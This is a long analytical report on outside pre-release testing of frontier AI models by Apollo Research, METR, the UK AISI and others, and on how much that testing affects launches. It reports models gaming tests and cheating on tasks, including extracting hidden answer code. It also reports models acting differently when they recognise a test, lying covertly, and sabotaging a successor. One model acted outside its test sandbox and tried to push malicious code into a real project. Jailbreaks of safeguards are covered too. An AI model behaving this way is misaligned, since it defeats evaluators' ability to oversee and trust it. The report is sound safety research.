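Evaluation awareness already complicated the Claude Opus 4 tests. Models checked the date and file sizes, noticed that they were implausible, and concluded that the scenario was not real. Apollo Research had to fix its scenarios, but found that models' chains of thought showed them recognizing a test and taking this into account in less than 1% of cases.

Apollo gave no formal assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, because the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote. Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but it concluded that it could not learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time. It added that its work should not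 count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access.

Lack of time was therefore part of the problem. Apollo had no conclusion to offer. It did not object to the release or advise against it, and its decision was not a hidden warning.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how awareness weakens a good result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, that a test exposes 80% of misaligned models, and that aligned models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%:

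(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose that a misaligned model recognizes the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test exposes only 8% of misaligned models, and a pass leaves the chance at about 9%:

(0.1 × 0.92) / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9) ≈ 0.09

The evaluator has done the same work but learned almost nothing from the model passing. Bad behavior would still be informative, although a developer could argue that the model was playing along with an obviously fictional scenario.

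How often a model remarks on being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognizes a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, found such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, the newer model chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. Apollo's report of frequent remarks came from different tests, so the rate depends on the scenario. Forkast reported that Apollo found remarks about alignment tests in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model recognizes tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often.

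Anthropic could investigate further because it had access to the model's internals. It suppressed internal patterns associated with being tested and saw modest increases in some bad behavior, especially cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that if Claude Opus 4.6 were much less aware of being tested, it would behave only slightly worse than its tests suggested. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators need this white-box access too. Without it, they must either accept the developer's answer about awareness or report that they cannot tell.

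An evaluator has very little leverage when its report is inconclusive, because the developer can release the model anyway. Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 at least gave Anthropic something specific to answer in public. If Anthropic had promised to wait for a positive verdict, it would have had to delay Claude Opus 4.6, because Apollo couldn't reach one. It had made no such promise, so Apollo could have had more time for experiments only if Anthropic had chosen to postpone the launch.

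Evaluators may not regain that leverage even if models behave better. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought traditional predeployment tests alone could not determine whether they had.

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* proposed that outside evaluators examine how developers train a model as well as how the final version behaves. The evaluators would test snapshots throughout training, because signs of scheming might appear and then vanish before the end. They would also inspect training data and review a log of what the developer noticed and how it responded. Such a log for Claude Opus 4 could have shown whether Anthropic started repairing the model before or after hearing from Apollo.

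Apollo expects these assessments to be much harder to arrange than predeployment tests, partly because developers would have to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets. But the work can run alongside training, so it does not have to delay a release. This also limits the assessments' influence, because a developer can launch before the results are ready unless it has agreed to wait for them.

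## When METR's findings arrived relative to release dates

METR's twelve evaluations in partnership with developers all covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR's list has a date for every report, which allows comparison with the models' release dates. The lag in the table is the number of days from a model's release to METR's public report.

| Model | Released | METR's report | Lag (days) | Known access or delivery date |
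| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and Claude | 14 March 2023 | 17 March 2023 | 3 | Early versions only; length unknown |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 86 | Tested after the text version launched |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1 | 22 October and 5 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 101 and 57 | Unknown |
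| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | About a week, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 | Unknown |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | "Relatively short" |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | Interim report to OpenAI on 1 August |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 | Unknown |
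| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (preview), 9 July 2026 (general) | 26 June 2026 | 0 and −13 | Final version; length unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 | 10 business days |

None of the twelve reports called for a developer to hold a model back.

Seven of the twelve reports came out on the day of the release or preview, including all five since April 2025. Until Claude Opus 5.5, every same-day report was about an OpenAI model, while reports on Anthropic's models came out between three days and more than four months after release. Partnership with a developer did not always make METR faster. Its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 39 days after release, compared with 44 days for DeepSeek-R1, which METR studied without the company's involvement.

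METR has also tested models that are not on this list. It ran capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Anthropic cited METR's testing in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a METR report in the system card for the next version. A short online summary titled *METR* describes a pre-release test of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The twelve partnership reports are therefore a sample of METR's work with developers, and outsiders cannot tell how representative it is.

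### Publication is not delivery

A developer usually hears an evaluator's findings before the public does, so a long lag between release and publication does not prove that the findings came too late. OpenAI described the 2023 tests of GPT-4 in the system card it published at launch, three days before METR published its own account. METR could have given Anthropic its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet months before publishing them, or it could have begun work only after the launch, as happened with GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's system card, METR and Apollo worked on GPT-4o after its text version was public.

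Rerunning tests, adding a second model to the same report, and getting the developer's required approval of the text can all delay METR's publication. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal teams both had to review and approve METR's post.

A lag of zero is just as hard to interpret. If METR's text appears in a system card on launch day, the developer must have had it beforehand, but perhaps for only a day or two. A company can also time an evaluator's post to appear with its own announcement. A result's influence depends on when the people deciding on the release learned it, and that date is public for only one of the twelve, GPT-5.

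### o3 and the shortening of tests

METR described its evaluation of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, as preliminary. It had tested the models in a "relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. METR expected that more effort would draw out better performance.

METR measured how well the models did on its software and research tasks and caught o3 cheating on some of them, but it could not put a firm upper limit on o3's capabilities. It also warned that its tests would not detect every kind of adversarial behavior, and that testing a model's capabilities before deployment was not enough to manage risk.

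One limit on the o3 tests was a cap of two million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, on each attempt at a task. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the organization had originally set the cap high enough not to matter, but acknowledged that it was possibly outdated. By November 2025 METR was allowing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, and saw only modest gains beyond five million. The comparison is loose because the newer model's set-up used more tokens for each action, but it suggests that o3 might have done somewhat better with a larger budget. Evaluators have little time to check this when they are hurried.

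Five days before the o3 launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. They said some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

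OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This answer is reasonable for OpenAI's own tests, which staff can rerun on each new snapshot, but weaker for outside evaluators, who cannot start until OpenAI gives them a model and may first need to adapt their tools to it.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR's published remarks support them. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for about a week before the model's launch in February 2025. It thought the model was unlikely to pose large risks, but wrote that this belief came mainly from its general understanding of such models. The test results were consistent with what it already believed.

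### GPT-5: more information, six days before launch

OpenAI gave METR much more access for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR could read the model's reasoning, and it used another AI system to search that reasoning for signs of deception. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, or "sandbagging".

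That conclusion depends on how OpenAI trained the model. When a model does badly on a dangerous task and its reasoning shows an honest attempt, this is good evidence of inability only if OpenAI has not trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR cannot see the training, so it asked OpenAI about it.

OpenAI's answers made up the "assurance checklist". METR redacted some of the GPT-5 wording, but when it repeated the exercise three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of what OpenAI had told it:

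- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend OpenAI expected from its increases in computing power.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

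METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. The checklist therefore covers gaps that outside testing could not fill, but it relies on the developer's word. It still has some value, because a former employee or a later investigation could expose a false answer to a specific question, which makes lying riskier for a company than saying nothing.

With this information, METR could make a broader claim than it had about o3, covering both GPT-5 and the models OpenAI might soon build from it. METR judged that, without a dramatic break in the trend, further incremental development was very unlikely to produce AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid jump in capabilities. It judged the same of AI that can acquire computing resources and keep them running without human help. METR also examined the risk of a model sabotaging its own developer,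 but it left most of that question out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It did so because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought that a convincing answer might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before OpenAI launched GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore meets the timing condition for influence. OpenAI could have postponed the launch, but it could hardly have retrained the model and had METR test it again.

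Outsiders know little about what the interim report contained. Sato listed three things METR removed from its public report: details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some of the context around the interim report. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, which answers the concern that OpenAI censored bad news. But the missing context might have helped show what OpenAI knew a week before release and whether anyone there acted on it.

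### Claude Opus 5.5: two weeks for a narrower question

The latest report on the list concerns Claude Opus 5.5. METR had access to the model through Anthropic's API for 10 business days, half the time described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European code of practice (METR, 2026). It tested the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

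METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 now would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the model can help answer the first question. The second is about what happened inside the company over the previous months, and an outsider cannot learn much about that by sending tasks to an API.

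Anthropic wrote in the system card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing had produced findings consistent with this. However, METR stated that it had not designed its work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not try to assess whether the model was aligned.

Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed a conclusion, but the public has no independent first draft to compare with the final version. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), then named METR near the top as one of the groups that had tested the model before release. This publicity may give METR a little leverage, since a company that advertises its outside tests would find it awkward to explain why an evaluator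 had stopped working with it.

METR revisited research acceleration in October 2026 with far better access to Anthropic. Much of the evidence it saw was still ambiguous, and METR reported that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about it. A two-week test of one model therefore seems unlikely to have settled the question.

### Twelve evaluations and no documented delay

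None of the twelve partnership evaluations has a publicly documented effect on a model's release date, and neither developer has credited any of them with leading to an added safeguard. Their clear effect is on disclosure. METR's findings appear in system cards, and METR publishes its own account of how it reached them.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest to an exception. R&D World reported that OpenAI first offered it only to "trusted partners". Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July 2026, 13 days after METR's report. This is the only time METR has published a partnership report before a model's general release. But OpenAI attributed the restricted preview to a government access process and did not mention METR as a reason. It accepted the process while working with the Trump administration on rules for future releases, and said it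 did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

One explanation for the lack of delays is that the models were safe enough to release, at least on the risks that concerned METR, so neither METR nor the developers had a reason to seek a delay. METR's conclusions support this. For example, it found low risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research.

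The other explanation is that the process could not have stopped a launch even if METR had found a problem. METR had no vote on any release, and no developer had publicly promised to wait for its approval. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's review was informally about confidentiality and had not changed METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. For that reason, METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still valued the arrangement because it let the two organizations test how outside evaluation might work without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

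The number of delays doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose METR could force a delay whenever it found a serious problem, and it found one in 5% of evaluations. There would still be a 54% chance (0.95^12) that twelve evaluations would pass without a delay. If it found serious problems in 20% of evaluations, the chance would fall to 7%. The 5% and 20% rates are hypothetical, but twelve launches without a delay would be unsurprising whether METR had no power to delay releases or had that power and rarely found serious problems.

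The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is more informative than the count, because METR's main measurement failed. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably. METR considered none of its figures robust. It based its view that the model was not far ahead of others largely on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

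OpenAI opened its preview on the day METR published this. OpenAI had not made a clear measurement a condition of release, and METR, which still thought the danger was limited, did not ask it to. Such a condition would have delayed the release at least until METR had built better tests.

Both explanations are therefore probably right about these launches. METR found no strong reason to stop any of them, and developers would have had no obligation to listen if it had. That lack of obligation does no harm as long as models stay well below the dangerous level. It starts to matter when an evaluator can no longer confidently say that models are well below that level. According to METR's account of its own measurements, this was already becoming difficult to say in June 2026.

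### Testing at release comes after internal use

METR has a deeper objection to the timing of its own evaluations. In an essay of 17 January 2025 titled "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment", METR argued that testing just before release makes sense for products whose main danger is to the customer, such as cars, toys and medical devices. A powerful AI model can do harm while the developer is still keeping it to itself, in three ways:

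- Someone may steal the model. Testing it before release does little to prevent theft.
- Employees may misuse it, for ideological or practical reasons, while the public does not know that it exists.
- The model may pursue goals that nobody intended. If staff are already using it as an agent, it could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, and it might misbehave even during training.

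METR wanted developers to take precautions early, as researchers who study dangerous pathogens must do long before anyone uses their results. It asked developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also called for stronger security and internal monitoring, published rules for deciding whether to go ahead, and better protection for whistleblowers.

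Part of the argument is that a test at release comes after training, the step that is hardest to reverse. A company can end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from the public or stopping its staff from using it. But once a trained model exists, thieves can steal it even if nobody is running it.

METR still wanted developers to do predeployment testing, which it called likely necessary for responsible deployment. Such testing can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime, for example, or from spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. The results of earlier testing may not hold for the final model, as with GPT-4, so an evaluator may have to repeat much of the work.

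METR tried to get around the problem by forecasting. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, it projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, choosing the fast end of the plausible range. It assumed OpenAI might have been using a similar model internally about two months before the release. In METR's worst case, a model could complete half of the software tasks that take a human about 13.5 hours by April 2026. METR thought most ways of doing the calculation would give a figure below 20 hours, which it considered still too low for either of the dangers it was studying.

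A forecast like this can be useful even if it appears on launch day, because it comes before the developer's next decision. But it is reliable only if the trend behind it continues. METR could not rule out a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power, and OpenAI would know about either long before METR did.

Under the two-month assumption, the lags in the table are longer when measured from first internal use. If OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for 60 days before its release, METR's report, published on release day, came 60 days after internal use began. On the same assumption, the interim GPT-5 report, which reached OpenAI six days before launch, came about 54 days after staff started using the model. The true figures could be larger or smaller, since METR's list has no dates for first internal use. Tests scheduled around a launch cannot close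 the gap between first internal use and METR's findings, and in 2026 METR turned to assessing what whole companies were running internally, including unreleased models.

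## Safeguards repaired after outside testing

Some outside testers, unlike METR and Apollo, mainly try to break the safeguards that keep people from misusing a model. Developers have repaired many of the weaknesses these testers reported, sometimes within a day. But most of the documented repairs followed work by government institutes rather than nonprofits.

Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on a range of harmful requests. OpenAI focused on preventing these because it expects that anyone building a biological weapon would need a model's help for weeks or months.

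### ChatGPT Agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran two automated monitors on every conversation, and set up a process for banning suspicious users.

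Two nonprofits tested ChatGPT Agent. One of them, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking the safeguards and found three partial weaknesses, which got past some layers of defense but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI does not say whether it repaired the three weaknesses.

SecureBio mainly measured capability. Eight of its staff used a version of the model without the usual refusals, and found that it could make some tasks easier for a malicious actor than earlier models did. This finding supports having safeguards but does not show a flaw in them. SecureBio's experts also helped OpenAI work out how attackers might use the model. During that process, experts raised the danger of the model helping people who already have expertise, which OpenAI's formal threshold did not cover. OpenAI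 addressed this danger before launch but does not say which experts raised it, so SecureBio may or may not deserve the credit.

Commercial testers played a smaller part. Signature Science, a national security contractor, checked whether the model could help design new biological threats and found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources. Another contractor recruited novices to answer questions with and without the product. OpenAI does not mention repairing any safeguards as a result of either exercise.

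OpenAI also recruited 16 individual experts with relevant PhDs. They submitted 179 examples, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either patched each of those 16 examples or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the most serious weaknesses. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven but did not wait for a retest before release. When it published the system card, it still planned to send AISI the updated system for more testing. On launch day, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited outside researchers to look for further universal jailbreaks.

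AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looked instead for flaws that put the product's users at risk. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit them, then demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. CAISI had early access but apparently found the flaws in the released product. If so, its findings could not have affected the launch.

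### GPT-5

AISI's work for OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, though AISI and OpenAI chose not to tie it to a single launch. Their teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off account bans so testers could keep working. METR's interim report came six days before the launch, but AISI had about three months, which was long enough for OpenAI to repair a weakness and for AISI to attack the system again.

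AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train the classifiers that screen conversations. OpenAI has not said how many it fixed. The reports covered both products' safeguards and may include the seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent, so the two figures cannot be added.

According to OpenAI, AISI believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

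This case meets most of the conditions for counterfactual influence. AISI's findings came early enough for OpenAI to act before the launches, and OpenAI itself documents that it made changes in response. It is harder to judge whether the findings were new to OpenAI. The company writes that outside experts help it spot problems it "might otherwise miss", but it wrote this while promoting the partnership. Its other safeguard testing took more than 5,000 hours and might have found some of the same flaws. AISI still probably made the safeguards stronger at launch than they would otherwise have been.

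### GPT-5.6

OpenAI and AISI repeated the exercise in 2026 with GPT-5.6, this time focusing on cyberattacks. Penligent, a security vendor that summarized the system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks AISI had reported and mitigated them before release. AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

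OpenAI had also searched for jailbreaks itself. NeuralTrust, another vendor, cites a figure of more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips for that search. If much of that work came before AISI's tests, AISI found weaknesses that OpenAI's automated methods had missed.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also attributes GPT-5.6's restricted preview to a reported request from the US government. There is no sign that AISI's findings were the reason.

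| Model | Tester | Testing period | Weaknesses reported | Repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent | FAR.AI (nonprofit) | 40 hours over 2 weeks | 3 partial | Not stated |
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 experts recruited by OpenAI | Not stated | 16 above OpenAI's thresholds | Patched or judged acceptable before release |
| ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI (government) | Four rounds | 7 universal attacks | All 7 |
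| ChatGPT Agent | US CAISI (government) | July 2025 | 2 security flaws | Both, within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI (government) | May to August 2025 | More than a dozen reports | Some; total not stated |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI (government) | Several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round | All reported attacks, before release |

None of these accounts describes a launch that OpenAI postponed because of what outside testers found.

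### Why developers act on these findings

A tester who finds a jailbreak can give the developer a working example, so they don't have to argue about the model's intent. The repair is often a change to a filter, a product setting or an enforcement rule, which is far less disruptive than retraining the model or missing a launch date. The developer usually wants the repair anyway. OpenAI, for example, had already committed to strong biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, and a public jailbreak would have embarrassed it. After the repair, the tester can retry the attack to check whether it still works.

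Findings about a model's aims are harder to act on than flaws in its safeguards. When Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could reply that the test scenarios were unrealistic, and no single retest could have resolved the disagreement.

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes one agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

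The weakness in the test set-up was easy to deal with. AISI stopped enabling internet access by default, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

Working out what the behavior implied about the model took much longer. AISI first reported the incident on 4 August, and its analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came out 80 days later. The team reran the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models. A developer cannot fix this by adjusting a filter, and it is hard to know what would count as a successful repair.

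Anthropic had something like a retest in a simulation. Ticong reports that the next model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behavior. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, more than seven weeks before AISI's analysis came out. The incident did affect what Anthropic told the public. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

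### Flaws that remain after a repair

Repairing every reported flaw does not make a safeguard adequate, because testers may have found only a fraction of the flaws. Ecologists estimate animal populations from how often two separate searches turn up the same animals, and the same method works here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team finds seven jailbreaks and another team, working separately, finds six, including two of the first team's seven. The second team therefore seems to find about two-sevenths of what exists, which puts the total at 21:

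6 ÷ (2/7) = 21

The two teams found 11 different jailbreaks between them, so about ten remain after the developer fixes those 11. The true number is probably higher, because some jailbreaks are easy for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap between the teams' findings. OpenAI does not report how much its testers' findings overlapped for ChatGPT Agent, although that would have been more informative than the number of patches.

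OpenAI accepts that people may discover new universal jailbreaks after a launch. It considers the remaining risk low enough because these jailbreaks are hard to find, because it may ban users who look for them, and because it expects to learn of public ones and fix them quickly. This is OpenAI's own judgment, though it may well be right. If OpenAI had promised to hold GPT-5.6 back until AISI completed a round of testing without finding a universal jailbreak, it could not have launched the model when it did.

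The US government briefly applied a much stricter standard in June 2026, when it imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5. The Commerce Department had raised concerns that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Anthropic disabled both models but objected that the same standard would halt essentially all new releases across the industry, since no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (Fortune, 2026). Unlike the government, the outside testers of OpenAI's models had no legal power to take a model off the market over this kind of weakness. They also had no agreed standard for how much resistance is enough.

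### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

AISI's record depends on developers continuing to send it models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable US organizations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Outsiders cannot easily check that, because the British government does not routinely disclose which models AISI tests. In January a minister declined to tell Parliament whether several developers had provided their latest models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*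 (2026).

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the closest thing to an explanation, a line from the launch announcement. In it, Anthropic said that only a set of US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad.

A more likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".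 Anthropic appeared to have complied.

The explanation is plausible, but two other cases are hard to reconcile with it. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that model came out in the same week as Mythos 5.1. AISI had also tested Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting it to selected US organizations. The US government may have finished its own review of those two models sooner, or Anthropic may have followed the request more strictly than OpenAI did.

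Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in time for its findings to change the safeguards before people used the model. AISI had reported the previous model's behavior only weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

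On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the return of access, by which time Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days. American developers are still not required to share unreleased models with AISI, but according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), they can now do so without going against the administration.

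## Joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI on covert behavior

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI worked together on training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to deceive people. Unlike a jailbreak, which a developer can often block by changing a filter, deceptive behavior comes from a model's training, which outside evaluators rarely see. OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments. OpenAI also let Apollo read the models' hidden chains of thought, at a limited rate, throughout the project.

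Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), published that September, said Apollo did not think current models were capable of the most concerning forms of scheming, because they did not pursue unintended aims over long periods. The researchers therefore measured a simpler behavior, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. For example, a model takes a covert action when it knowingly reports a failed task as finished.

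In one test, the researchers asked o3 to grade a record of itself underperforming on purpose, and told it that OpenAI would not deploy the model if anyone found out. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it guessed it was being tested. In rare cases it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning and lied.

### Teaching a model to reason about principles

The researchers used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The main principle forbade covert actions and strategic deception, whether direct or indirect. Others required the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it could not comply. The model also had to share its reasoning and intentions with humans, and could never justify deception by appealing to a greater good.

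Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, described the training in a talk called *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

1. The researchers showed the model the principles and ran it through training tasks. They kept only the runs in which it acted openly and gave the principles as its reason.
2. They trained the model to imitate those runs without the principles in front of it, so that it would learn to recall them.
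3. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a grader (usually an automated one) scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The grader scored only the model's actions, because rewarding good-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

The training tasks were narrow. Each came with a rule that the model had to break secretly to finish the task, so the right response was to refuse and say why. A model could have scored perfectly by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

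The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments. Different researchers built them with different methods. They covered sabotage, cheating on tasks and deliberate underperformance, in settings ranging from software engineering to corporate offices and strategy games.

### A thirtyfold fall, with exceptions

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
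| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Runs in which o3 wrote that it was being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Runs in which o4-mini wrote that it was being tested | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Deception in OpenAI's test based on ordinary chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30 in both models. The researchers counted an action as covert only if the chain of thought showed clear intent, and Hobbhahn said that about six people spent several days reading every flagged case. But the first stage of training selected for reasoning that sounded principled, so a model that had only learned to sound better would also produce fewer confirmed cases. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double every figure, both before and after training, which would leave the proportional reduction about the same.

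Some of the remaining cases were serious. Sometimes a model ignored the principles completely, or quoted them and deceived anyway. Very rarely, it invented a principle that required it to lie.

The researchers also deliberately trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor called "GPT-5", which it never had access to, and then gave it the anti-scheming training. Afterward, it sabotaged much less, and when it still did, it tended to disclose it. With more probing, however, the researchers could still find secret sabotage. They also had not taught the model to resist the anti-scheming training, as a determined schemer might.

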